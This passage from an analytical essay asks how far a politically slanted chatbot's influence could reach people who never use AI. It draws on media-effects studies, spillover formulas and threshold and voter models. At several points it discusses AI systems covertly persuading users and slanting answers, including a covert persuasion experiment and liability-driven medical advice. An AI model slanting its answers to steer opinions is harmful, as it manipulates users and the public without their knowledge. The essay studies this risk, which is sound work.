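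The users who saw the most Russian posts were also poor targets for conversion. Strong Republicans, most of whom probably supported Donald Trump already, saw about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or independents. In the final month before the election, users saw an average of four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. The study found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's opinions or votes. It could not show cause and effect, and it did not cover other platforms or the hacked e-mails from the same Russian campaign.

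Most of the people counted in a figure like 32 million may thus have had very little exposure to the operation. The same could be true of a chatbot with a billion users. In the covert experiment, however, exposure was more even, since about half the users received the argument at least once. A slant in the wording of every answer would spread exposure still more evenly, because it would not depend on a conversation offering a chance to make the argument.

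### Who the non-users are

If effects differ between people, the share of non-users no longer determines how much protection they provide. Suppose a channel would move 5 percent of the population by 20 points and nobody else. If everyone used it, average opinion would shift by 1 point. If 51 percent of the population are non-users, the shift, ignoring spillover, depends on how many of the susceptible people are non-users.

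| Share of susceptible people who use the channel | Average shift | Reduction due to non-users |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 points | 0% |
| 70% | 0.70 points | 30% |
| 49%, the same as everyone else | 0.49 points | 51% |
| None | 0 points | 100% |

In general, the shift equals r × m + c, where r is the reach, m is the average effect the channel would have if everyone used it, and c is the covariance between using the channel and being susceptible to it. c is positive if susceptible people are more likely to be users, and negative if they are less likely. The earlier formula, which applied the same direct effect at every level of reach, left out c.

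There is reason to expect a positive covariance between using chatbots and being persuaded by them, because many non-users stay away out of distrust for chatbots' answers and would probably resist a chatbot if they did use it. In the covert experiment, the estimated effect was 0.060 standard deviations among users who had trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 among those who had not, but that difference could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, many of the people who stay away by choice would be harder to persuade than users are, so their absence reduces AI influence by less than their share of the population.

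Other evidence points towards a negative covariance. People often choose channels they already agree with, as Republicans did with Fox News, and a channel can't convert people who are already convinced. Some people who don't use a channel because they lack skills or money might also be easy to mislead if they got access. For them, non-use could prevent a large direct effect, unless someone passes the same message on.

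The persuasion experiments can't settle which tendency is stronger, because everyone in them agreed to talk to a chatbot or at least to take paid online surveys. A trial would have to recruit people who don't use chatbots, give a random half of them free access and some help using one, and compare how far a slanted system moves that half with how far it moves existing users.

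## How far influence has travelled beyond a channel's audience

Some of the best evidence on spillover comes from places where hills block a broadcast, so one village misses a station that the next village receives. The people in the two villages may be much alike, whereas users and non-users of a channel usually differed before the channel arrived.

Comparing the two villages, like comparing users and non-users of a chatbot, measures only the gap d × (1 − s) rather than the direct effect, because people without reception may have heard about the broadcasts from others. Finding no gap can mean either that the channel had no effect or that its effect spread to everybody.

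### West German television around Dresden

In the 1980s most East Germans could watch West German television, and most did. About a tenth of the population lived out of range, mainly in the north-east and around Dresden in the south-east. Many scholars believed the broadcasts had weakened communist rule by showing viewers a freer and richer country. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) tested this with a formerly secret survey of 3,564 East Germans, mostly teenagers and young adults. An East German research institute ran the survey between November 1988 and February 1989, months before the Berlin Wall fell. Respondents filled in unmarked questionnaires in groups and put them in a sealed urn, which gave them some reason to answer honestly.

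In the Dresden district 64 percent of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2 percent in the seven other districts. Simply comparing viewers with non-viewers would have been misleading, because people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller therefore used the district as an *instrument*, something that changes whether people watch but does not otherwise affect their opinions. In its simplest form, the estimated effect of watching is

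(difference in average opinion between districts) / (difference in the share who watch).

If average opinion differs by 0.1 points and the share who watch differs by 65 percentage points, the effect of watching is 0.1/0.65, or about 0.15 points. It applies to people who watch if they have reception and don't if they lack it.

Watching West German television made young East Germans more supportive of the regime. It raised agreement with statements such as "I feel closely attached to East Germany" by 0.19 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale. The most likely reason is that people watched mainly for entertainment, which made life under communism more bearable. Watching also raised satisfaction with leisure options by 0.40 points on a five-point scale.

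Applications to emigrate fit this explanation. Within the Dresden district, counties with no reception averaged 6.0 new applications a year per 1,000 residents between 1985 and 1988, compared with 2.8 in counties with at least partial reception. After the town of Weissenberg illegally put up a satellite dish, local officials pleaded to keep it. They reported that residents had become more content and had withdrawn all their applications to leave.

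The main weakness is that nearly all the people without reception came from one district, Dresden, so anything else unusual about it could explain the result. Kern and Hainmueller found that the district resembled the others in income-related measures, housing, occupations and its votes in the 1946 elections. They also got a similar result from an earlier survey when they replaced Dresden with Greifswald, a north-eastern town with poor reception, although only 167 people there had answered. Nobody can tell whether older East Germans reacted the same way.

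For this kind of influence, s was evidently below 1. People in Dresden had relatives and colleagues elsewhere who watched West German television, yet the gap remained. A cousin in Leipzig could describe last night's film but not pass on the pleasure of watching it. Similarly, people may be unable to pass on the comfort they get from talking to a chatbot, but they can easily repeat its claim about a candidate.

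### The protests of 1989

News of a protest is also easy to repeat. In autumn 1989 West German television reported the demonstrations against the East German government, while East German media first ignored and then denounced them. Kern (2011), in *Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes*, matched counties without West German television reception to similar counties with it and found no difference in how fast or how far protest spread. If people had needed television to learn that others were protesting, protest should have spread more slowly in the counties without reception. In a survey of college students, watching West German television had not made them more likely to protest.

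The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) noted that the matched counties might still differ in other ways, though it could not suggest any. A later study by Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, which they describe in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015), accounted for more than 20 county characteristics. It used records of 2,734 protest events, mostly from the police and the Ministry of State Security, and again found no effect of reception.

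These results could mean that television did not bring people out to protest. They could also mean that it did, but that people who saw a march on the evening news told people in Dresden about it by telephone or on the train the next day. In that case s is close to 1, and counties with and without reception look the same even though television affected both. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern reached the same conclusion when they allowed for protest to spread between places and for other sources of political news. That makes the second explanation less likely, but a model of spread between places can easily miss news that travels across a whole country in a day.

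Grdešić, in *Television and protest in East Germany's revolution, 1989-1990*, compared days instead of places and got a different answer. West German coverage of protests was associated with an increase in protest during the first phase of the revolution. This pattern would appear if coverage affected the entire country, but also if reporters went wherever a movement was already growing.

East Germany had also seen an uprising in June 1953, which observers on both sides blamed on RIAS, a radio station in the American sector of Berlin. In *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff compared towns with stronger and weaker signals and found no evidence that the station had spread the protests. Their results suggest that personal ties did more than the broadcasts to spread them.

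### Hate radio in Rwanda

The strongest evidence of influence beyond a broadcaster's range comes from the Rwandan genocide. Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians from the Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, which Hutu extremists had set up the year before, called Tutsi "cockroaches" and urged listeners to kill them.

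Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used maps of Rwanda's hills to work out which parts of 1,065 villages could receive RTLM radio. He compared villages within the same small administrative area, where reception depended largely on whether a hill happened to stand between the village and the transmitter. He measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted. About 77,000 of the prosecutions were for organised violence, mostly by militias, and about 433,000 were for violence by other civilians.

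A village with full reception had 62 to 69 percent more participants than one with none. Reception of Radio Rwanda, a state station with much less extreme content, made no detectable difference, so a radio signal alone was not enough to raise participation.

Militia violence also rose in villages within 10 kilometres of places that could hear RTLM, whether or not those villages could hear it themselves. Yanagizawa-Drott found no sign of this effect further away. Violence by other civilians did not spill over in this way.

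| | Participants attributed to RTLM | Share of that kind of violence |
|---|---|---|
| Militia violence, direct effect | about 6,000 | 7.7% |
| Militia violence, spillover | about 16,000 | 22.3% |
| Violence by other civilians, direct effect | about 28,000 | 6.5% |
| All violence | about 51,000 | 9.9% |

The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding and the way Yanagizawa-Drott ran the simulations. Among militias, spillover accounted for well over twice as many participants as the direct effect. Giving reception to one more person in a neighbouring village had only about a fifth of the effect of giving it to one more person in the village itself, but the total was large because about 20 times as many people lived within 10 kilometres of a village as lived in it.

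These estimates imply rough values of s for militia violence. If a fifth of the people nearby could receive RTLM, participation rose by about 50 percent in a village with no reception and by about 150 percent in one with full reception, which makes s about 0.34. If half could, the rises were about 180 and 360 percent, and s was about 0.49. So s grew with the station's reach. The margin of error is wide, and at the bottom of the confidence interval for the neighbours' effect, the first value falls from 0.34 to 0.13. For violence by other civilians, the best estimate of s is about zero.

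Errors in the reception maps could create a false spillover. If the map wrongly shows a village as out of range, its neighbours' reception may better indicate what its residents heard, so the effect of their own listening could be mistaken for an effect of their neighbours'. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that plausible errors would produce an apparent neighbours' effect of 0.16 in his statistical model, against the 2.04 he found. Errors twice as bad would produce 0.42, which is below the confidence interval for his estimate.

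### What the perpetrators said

The political scientist Scott Straus doubts that radio drove most of the killing. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he points out that the station did not cover the whole country, and that many of its most extreme recorded broadcasts date from after mid-May, when most of the victims were already dead. He also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. Of those who answered, 85 percent said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said that an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them in person.

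Straus's respondents had reasons not to be fully truthful, and blaming whoever gave the orders may have been a more useful excuse than blaming the radio. But even if they all told the truth, their answers are compatible with a large spillover. A man whom militiamen recruited at a bar would not mention the radio, although the militiamen might have come because of it. Straus found that the minority who said radio had incited them were more likely to have been leaders and to have committed more violence. He concludes that radio had "marginal and conditional effects" and catalysed some key people. That is close to what the two-step flow would predict, and hard to reconcile with the popular picture of a nation obeying its radios.

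Another criticism is that radio reception is a poor measure of who listened. Danning makes this argument in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, published by the American free-speech group FIRE. Rwandans often listened in groups, and many farmed hillsides where the signal was better than at home. One militia member listened to RTLM on the roof of his shop in the mornings, then climbed down and told people what he had heard.

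If people walked from a village without reception to one that had it, some of the apparent spillover was direct listening. The people who gathered below the man on the roof, however, heard the message from him. This was spillover within a single village, which a study that compares villages counts as part of the direct effect.

Danning also found that leaving reception out of the statistical model hardly worsened its predictions of how many people took part. This is weaker evidence against an effect than it seems, because a factor that caused a tenth of the violence can still add little to a prediction that already uses population, location and other local conditions.

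Yanagizawa-Drott found that RTLM had less effect where more Hutu household heads had been to primary school and where more people could read. He suggests that people who could read could get other views from newspapers. This supports the digital-divide argument that people with fewer sources are easier to steer, at least when they hear the message themselves.

### From one voter to another

Experiments can more closely follow influence from one person to the next. For *Is Voting Contagious?* (2008), the political scientist David Nickerson sent canvassers to homes with two registered voters in Denver and Minneapolis before the 2002 primaries. Whoever opened the door heard either an appeal to vote or, for comparison, an appeal to recycle. Nickerson then looked up whether each resident had voted.

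The appeal to vote raised turnout by about 10 percentage points among people who opened the door and by about 6 points among the people they lived with, who had not spoken to the canvasser, so s was about 0.6 in this experiment. Because the comparison homes had also opened the door to a canvasser, the result does not simply reflect the kind of household that answers. But few ties are closer than sharing a home, and low turnout in primaries leaves many people to persuade. A colleague or neighbour would probably pass on much less.

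*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) tested influence through weaker ties. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, with a button to announce that they had voted and pictures of friends who had already pressed it. About 600,000 others saw the reminder without the pictures, and a similar number saw no reminder. The researchers checked public voting records for about 6 million people.

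The reminder with friends' pictures produced an estimated 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 among their friends. The version without the pictures had no measurable effect on turnout. On these figures, the indirect effect was more than four times the direct one.

This does not mean that s was above 4. Each friend had a tiny effect, and the total is large because each person had several close friends and the researchers added up the effects of a huge number of friendships. Any small error in the effect per friend would be multiplied too. More importantly for non-users, everyone in the experiment was on Facebook that day and 98 percent saw the reminder with pictures, so nearly all the friends who received this indirect push had also seen the reminder themselves. The study shows users reinforcing one another, which belongs mostly in d in the basic formula.

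Turnout may spread more easily than opinion. A person who is going to vote can ask a spouse to come along, and the spouse can agree without changing their mind. Almost nobody has a prepared argument against voting, and it is easy to see whether someone has voted. An opinion on immigration has to persuade people when it is retold, often to someone who knows the speaker's prejudices and has a reply ready. Neither voting experiment tested opinions in the same way, so this remains an inference, but it is consistent with the Rwandan results, in which militia violence, committed in organised groups, spread between villages while less organised violence did not.

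A slanted AI might therefore affect non-users more by getting people to act than by changing what they think. If a chatbot reminded only one party's supporters to vote, part of the effect would reach their spouses who never use it. Spouses often support the same party, so this would mostly help the party whose supporters got the reminders.

### Words that people pick up from chatbots

Researchers can look for AI influence in people's vocabulary without asking them their opinions. Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "meticulous", so a sudden rise in these words in human speech after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 suggests that people have picked them up. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues found such a rise in about 280,000 talks on academic YouTube channels.

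Academics often write their talks in advance, perhaps with a chatbot's help, so the rise could reflect AI writing read aloud. Conversation is a better test, and in 2025 the same team extended the study to more than 770,000 podcast episodes and again found an abrupt increase. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) examined 22 million words of unscripted talk from science and technology podcasts. Words that language models favour had become moderately more common since 2022, while their synonyms showed no consistent change. A general shift towards more formal speech is therefore a less likely explanation, although some of the favoured words may have been coming into fashion anyway.

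None of these studies isolates people who don't use AI. The recordings do not show who uses a chatbot, and academics and technology podcasters are more likely than most people to use one. A speaker who says "delve" may have picked it up from ChatGPT, from a colleague who uses ChatGPT or from an article that ChatGPT helped to write. The speaker could be a non-user only in the last two cases. A researcher could separate direct from indirect influence by asking speakers about their chatbot use and tracking the same words in the speech of those who have never used one.

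People pick up words more easily than opinions, because they adopt vocabulary without noticing and have little reason to resist it. Even a clear finding that non-users had adopted vocabulary from AI would therefore probably overstate how easily a political slant reaches them.

### Patients who did not get the chatbot

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured how a slanted AI affected its users and one way that effect might reach other people. The trial offered patients at a large Chinese public hospital a chatbot to consult before seeing a doctor. The chatbot attached a warning to 91 percent of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine and 88 percent of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 percent of the time. The researchers attribute this slant to AI companies' fear of legal liability, since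 recommending the wrong drug is riskier for a company than recommending an unnecessary test.

Over a month and more than 10,000 visits, the offer cut the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 percent, and raised the share who had a test by 2.7 points, from 23 percent. Only 17 percent of the patients who received the offer used the chatbot. Among these users, prescriptions fell by an estimated 27 points and tests rose by about 16. Doctors' judgement therefore did not cancel the slant, although doctors who described themselves as open to patients' views accounted for most of the change.

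To look for spillover, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to two groups. They offered the chatbot to half of the first group's patients and none of the second group's. If doctors had changed their habits after seeing patients who had consulted it, their remaining patients would also have received fewer prescriptions and more tests. The researchers found no such difference, and no lasting change in the doctors after the trial ended.

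This is evidence for an s near zero, but only for influence that passes through a doctor, and only at low exposure. Half of a doctor's patients received the offer and 17 percent of those took it up, so about one patient in twelve had used the chatbot. A doctor who hears the same request from every second patient might react differently. The trial also did not look at what patients told their families. Patients without the hospital's chatbot may still have used AI, since they could have asked another chatbot at home.

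### Why ordinary trials miss spillover

Most trials of media effects assign scattered individuals to use a medium or not, then compare the two groups. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, explains why such trials provide little evidence of what happens when a whole society adopts a technology. If one teenager quits social media for three weeks, her friends still show her posts, pass on their anxieties and arrange parties online without her. News outlets still choose stories that will do well on social media. The trial compares her with teenagers who stayed on social media but live in the same surroundings. Felton likens her to someone who quits smoking in a badly ventilated building full of smokers and keeps breathing their smoke.

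The difference is easy to see in symbols. Let Y(a, b) be a person's outcome, where a is 1 if that person uses the channel and 0 if not, and b is 1 if everybody around them uses it and 0 if nobody does. Felton defines the effects for quitting, but the same definitions work for use:

- local effect of using the channel: Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)
- global effect: Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)
- effect on a non-user whom users surround: Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

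An ordinary trial of a new chatbot estimates the local effect. The users of Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot, for example, were so scattered that few can have had a friend who was also using it, so there was almost no spillover to miss. In a trial that asks people to quit ChatGPT, however, both groups are surrounded by ChatGPT users. The trial therefore estimates Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1), which leaves out the influence that quitters and users both absorb from other people. If ChatGPT moves users by 2 points and non-users by 1.5, the estimate is half a point.

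Felton recommends cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole schools or towns instead of individuals, and says they could also help study widespread access to generative AI. Felton cites a 2026 social media trial of this kind by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani, which found suggestive evidence that the effect per person is larger when people quit together. The trial also shows a practical difficulty, because only about a third of the people around the main participants deactivated their accounts.

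### A trial that would measure s

To measure s for AI, researchers could recruit two groups in each of many towns: volunteers willing to use a free chatbot and people who don't use chatbots at all. In randomly chosen towns, the volunteers would get a chatbot with a slight slant on a harmless local question, such as whether the council should collect food waste separately. Volunteers in the other towns would get the same chatbot without the slant. The non-users would only answer surveys.

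Suppose that after six months 52 percent of volunteers in the slanted towns support separate collection, compared with 42 percent in the other towns. The direct effect d is 10 points. If support among non-users is 43 percent in the slanted towns and 40 percent in the others, spillover is 3 points, and s = 3/10 = 0.3. Each group is compared only with the same kind of people in other towns, so the result is not biased if volunteers and non-users hold different views from the start.

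The researchers could also vary the share of adults in a town who get the slanted chatbot, say 10, 30 or 50 percent. This would show whether s rises with reach, as the estimates from Rwanda imply.

The main obstacle is the number of towns required. People in the same town tend to resemble one another, so 100 answers from one town carry less information than 100 answers from 100 towns. If a trial surveys 100 non-users per town and the correlation between residents is a modest 0.01, detecting a 3-point spillover by the usual statistical standards takes nearly 90 towns with the slant and as many without. Detecting a 1-point spillover takes nearly 800 of each. Such a trial could therefore measure s for a slant that moves its users a good deal, but hardly for the faint political slants that cause the most concern.

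Influence would also spread between towns. In Rwanda it reached villages up to 10 kilometres away, and chatbot users have friends much further away. Any spread into the comparison towns would make both effects look smaller. Researchers might reduce it by assigning groups of people who mostly talk to one another, instead of towns, and could identify these groups from phone or social media contacts. No such design would capture changes in national newspapers or broadcasters, because these reach every town in the trial.

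A cheaper first study could use Nickerson's method. Researchers could recruit couples in which only one partner uses chatbots, give that partner either the slanted or the neutral version, and survey the other. The study would not need whole towns, and little influence would leak between households. Partners talk to each other more than most people do, so the result would probably be near the top of the range for s.

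## How large and how well placed a steered group must be

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter described two imaginary crowds that are almost identical, yet one riots and the other doesn't. Each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. The first crowd has 100 people, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and the riot grows until it includes everyone. The second crowd is the same, except that the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2. The person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody joins in because everyone else has a threshold of at least 2.

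The average threshold in the two crowds differs by a hundredth of a person. Someone using a formula for the average shift in a population could not distinguish the crowds, even with exact values of d, r and s, and so could not say whether a channel would start this riot.

### When one person is enough

Suppose a chatbot lowers each user's threshold for rioting by 1. Two people in the second crowd have a threshold of 2. If either of them uses the chatbot, that person follows the window-breaker and all 100 people riot. The riot stops at one person only if both are non-users. When 51 percent of people are non-users, this happens about a quarter of the time (0.51 × 0.51 = 26 percent). If ten people had that threshold instead of two, all ten would be non-users in about one in 800 crowds. One unreached person can therefore stop a cascade only if nobody else would join at that point.

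Discouraging protest through a chatbot is easier. Each person in the first crowd has a different threshold, so if the chatbot raises one user's threshold by 1, the riot stops when it reaches that user. Non-users can do little to prevent this, because one user with a low threshold is enough to stop the riot early.

When Granovetter added friendships to computer simulations of the second crowd, they rarely carried the riot past the gap to more than five or ten people. In the first crowd, friendships usually stopped the riot, often at a single person. Friendships can still lead someone to join sooner. In one of Granovetter's examples, people give a friend's behaviour twice the weight of a stranger's. Someone who needs to see half the crowd rioting will then join when only 48 of 100 people are, provided that 15 of those 48 are among the person's 20 friends.

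Chance can restart a stalled cascade, and it does so more reliably in larger groups. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds of 100 whose thresholds varied around an average of 25. When people followed their thresholds exactly, only a quarter of the crowds mobilised nearly everyone. When people acted against their thresholds about 3 percent of the time, all the crowds did so within 25 rounds. Crowds of 1,000 needed ten rounds, but the outcome in groups of ten remained hard to predict. The gap a non-user leaves in the chain may therefore stop a cascade in a small village but is unlikely to stop one in a large city.

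### When the spread of opinion matters

Granovetter's model also shows how a channel could start a riot without changing the average threshold. In each round, people join if the share of the crowd already rioting has reached their threshold, and the riot stops growing when nobody new joins. Granovetter tried bell-curve thresholds averaging 25 percent. As their standard deviation increased to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Just above 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100, because enough people now had very low thresholds to set off the rest.

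AI could widen the spread of thresholds in this way, since Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted writing made people look more extreme. The table applies Granovetter's rule to a channel that raises the standard deviation of its users' thresholds to 13 and leaves non-users' thresholds unchanged.

| Whom the channel affects | Rioters if the standard deviation starts at 11 | Rioters if it starts at 11.8 |
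|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 3 |
| 49 users in a crowd of 100 | 4 | nearly 100 |
| Everyone | nearly 100 | nearly 100 |

The non-users prevent the riot in the first case, a far larger effect than they could have on an average, but make no difference in the second. Nobody measures thresholds in real crowds this precisely, so an observer could not tell beforehand which case applied.

Even afterwards, it would be hard to tell whether a slanted chatbot's campaign had made a difference. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 gathered at random in a city where thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 99, just over half of the crowds would produce one rioter or none, because too few people with the lowest thresholds had happened to turn up. A protest that follows the campaign might have happened anyway, and the absence of one does not show that the campaign was harmless.

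### A quarter of a group

Experiments give a better idea of how large a minority must be to overturn a convention. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name.

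In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, an average of 6 percent of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the five where they made up 25 to 31 percent, most of the other members switched to it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

Centola and colleagues warn that 25 percent is not a universal figure. Their participants had no attachment to the name and were paid to agree, whereas people may care a lot about how they greet, marry or vote. A review, *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025), found average tipping points of 24 percent in models and 27 percent in empirical work. The range was 10 to 43 percent, and the reviewers stress that reaching a tipping point makes change possible rather than certain.

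The confederates also never wavered, which is a lot to expect of chatbot users. A channel that reaches 49 percent of a population would have to make about half of its users (25/49) equally stubborn to create a minority of 25 percent. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, a single open conversation persuaded 21 percent of people to take the chatbot's side. Even if everyone persuaded at that rate kept their new view, they would make up only about 10 percent of the population at 49 percent reach. If everyone used the chatbot, they would make up 21 percent, the same share as the largest minority that failed in the naming experiment.

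But norms can change in one group at a time. A quarter of a group of 24 is six people. If users and non-users are mixed at random, and 21 percent of users become committed converts, about 3 percent of groups will contain at least six converts. If the two belong to completely separate groups, 39 percent of the users' groups will, which is 19 percent of all groups. Separation keeps the new norm away from non-users, at least at first, but makes it much more likely to take hold somewhere. Non-users therefore do more to prevent a new norm from taking hold when they belong to the same clubs and workplaces as users.

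Isolated communities may have another kind of protection against new norms. Everall and colleagues distinguish *simple contagion*, where one contact is enough to pass something on, from *complex contagion*, where a person usually has to encounter it from several people before adopting it. Complex contagion needs a *wide bridge* between two communities, meaning many ties between their members. A villager's nephew in the city could spread a rumour from a chatbot to the village by himself, but he is much less likely to spread a new way of behaving.

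A steered group's influence also depends on how firmly people already agree. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) describes a simulation in which 80 AI agents argued against the majority view of 200 simulated people for 50 rounds. The AI agents were 29 percent of the total, a large enough share to overturn a convention in the naming experiment. They turned many of the simulated people against capitalism, on which the initial consensus was weak, but mostly moved people to neutrality on feminism, on which it was strong.

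### People who follow the majority

Many non-users will have no firm view on the matter a channel is pushing. In an experiment with fish, adding uninformed individuals made it harder for a determined minority to lead the group. Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues (2011), in *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups*, trained six golden shiners to swim to a blue target and five to swim to a yellow one. Shiners already like yellow, so the five had the stronger preference, and when the 11 fish swam together, the five usually led the shoal. The researchers then added five or ten untrained fish. The more they added, the more often the shoal followed the majority of six to the blue target.

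In the researchers' models, this happens because an individual without a preference does whatever most of its neighbours seem to be doing, which amplifies even a majority of one. The presence of such individuals also makes stubborn ones a smaller part of what everyone sees. But in a simulation with the same six and five, the benefit peaked as more uninformed individuals joined, then slowly declined because random movement outweighed the majority's small lead.

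Princeton University's *Less knowledge, more power* (2011) presented the result as a challenge to the idea that an outspoken minority can manipulate uncommitted voters. The evidence comes from fish and computer models. Each fish has a reason to go with the majority because a shoal has to stay together, but a voter can disagree with the neighbours without having to move away. People who don't use AI aren't necessarily uninformed either. A retired economist who avoids chatbots may have stronger views on tax than people who use them.

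If the result does carry over, undecided non-users would strengthen whichever side is already larger, so they would hold back a steered group only while it was a minority. Couzin and colleagues add that the process inhibits any determined minority, however good its view is. If a few people noticed that a popular chatbot was wrong, undecided non-users could make it harder for them to convince everyone else.

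### The voter model

In the *voter model*, followers have much less influence. Each person holds one of two opinions and, every so often, copies one randomly chosen neighbour. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, added *zealots*, committed members who never change their minds but whom others can copy. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the average share in favour settles at

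Z₊ / (Z₊ + Z₋),

where Z₊ is the number of committed supporters and Z₋ the number of committed opponents. The followers do not appear in the formula.

In a town of 1,000 with 40 committed supporters of a proposal and 60 committed opponents, support settles around 40 percent, whatever the other 900 people thought at the start. If a chatbot persuaded all 900 on a single day but left none of them committed, the effect would fade to roughly 37 percent of its original size by the time each person had updated their opinion about ten times. With fewer committed people in the same ratio, support would still return to around 40 percent, but more slowly.

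If the chatbot instead turns 20 followers into committed supporters, support settles at 60/(60 + 60) = 50 percent, although the chatbot has converted only 2 percent of the town. Undecided non-users do not prevent this. But if 30 of them came to oppose the proposal just as firmly, support would return to 60/(60 + 90) = 40 percent.

A chatbot that always gives the same answer can also act like a committed member. Suppose it supports the proposal, and 49 percent of the 900 followers take their opinion from it one time in twenty instead of copying a person. It then has the same effect as about 22 extra committed supporters (900 × 0.49 × 0.05), and support settles at 62/122, or 51 percent. If all the followers used it, support would reach 59 percent. Here even non-users with no views of their own reduce the shift, from about 19 percentage points to 11, because they never take the chatbot's answer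 directly, though they still end up copying people who did.

Non-users with views of their own limit a channel's influence more than those who merely follow others, but this depends on how followers copy. A fish-like follower copies the majority of its neighbours, whereas a follower in the voter model copies one person at random and so doesn't amplify a lead. Real people presumably do some of each. The review *Opinion Dynamics* describes versions of the voter model in which, once there are enough committed members, most followers side with the larger committed camp. If a channel makes its side the larger camp in such a population, the followers add to its influence.

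The voter model is also very crude, since the people in it have no reasons for their opinions and no memory of earlier ones. Its lasting lesson is probably that commitment matters more than being offline. A religious community, union or farmers' association whose members hold a settled view could counteract a channel even if many of them use it, while a much larger number of people who are simply offline might not.

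### Counting votes

In a secret ballot, each voter who switches sides changes the margin between the candidates by two votes, with no individual threshold to reach or convention to overturn. If users are a share v of voters, and a share k of those users switch, the margin moves by 2 × v × k. When users are half of voters and 1 percent of them switch, the margin moves by 2 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 1 percentage point. When users are 35 percent of voters and the same share of them switch, it moves by 0.7 points.

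Spillover narrows the difference. If non-users switch 0.3 times as often as users, the two figures become 1.3 and about 1.1 points.

In an election, the relevant figure is the share of voters who use chatbots, and older people are the least likely to use chatbots but the most likely to vote. In the Census Bureau's survey after the 2024 US presidential election, about three quarters of citizens aged 65 and over said they had voted, compared with fewer than half of those aged 18 to 24. The table combines Pew's figures on chatbot use with rounded estimates of each age group's size and turnout.

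| Age | Share of adults | Turnout | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 50% | 34% |
| 30–49 | 33% | 62% | 39% |
| 50–64 | 24% | 70% | 58% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 75% | 77% |

On these figures, non-users are 51 percent of adults but 53 percent of voters. If 1 percent of users switched their votes, the margin would move by about 0.93 points instead of 0.98. In a midterm election, when fewer young people vote, non-users might be about 55 percent of voters. These figures probably overstate non-users' share of voters, because the table leaves out income, and people with lower incomes are less likely to use chatbots and less likely to vote.

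Age therefore gives non-users slightly more weight in elections but hardly changes how much protection they provide. As in the referendum example, the closeness of the race matters far more.

### The people who decide for others

A judge has one vote on election day, like anyone else, but a judge's rulings can affect people who have never used a computer. *Generalized Langevin Models of Linear Agent-Based Systems* (2026) finds that, in its models, people who are closer in a network to committed members end up with opinions closer to theirs. Some people are close to almost everyone because they write the news, draft the rules or decide court cases.

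In a hypothetical rural district, 10 percent of residents use AI, but 80 percent of the few officials, teachers and editors do. If what those few decide or publish accounts for half of some local outcome, and the other residents account for the rest, AI users determine 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45 percent, of it. Someone who only counted non-users would conclude that the district was 90 percent protected from AI influence. There is now some evidence about how widely people in positions like those of officials, teachers and editors use AI.

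For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran an AI detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector labelled 9.1 percent of them as partly or fully AI-generated. The share was 1.7 percent at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones. Among articles in languages other than English, most of which were in Spanish, it was 31 percent. People who depend on a small local paper or a Spanish-language one are therefore more likely to read AI text than readers of a big national daily, whether or not they use AI themselves.

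Much of this text offers little room for a political slant. The detector flagged 27.7 percent of weather coverage but 4.3 percent of coverage of war and conflict. Opinion pages are more worrying. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, it flagged 4.5 percent of recent opinion articles, compared with 0.7 percent of news articles. Senators, governors and chief executives wrote some of the flagged pieces. A detector cannot show what AI contributed to an article that a person also worked on, and the AI may only have tidied the sentences. But when AI tidied the posts that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested, it also shifted the opinions in them.

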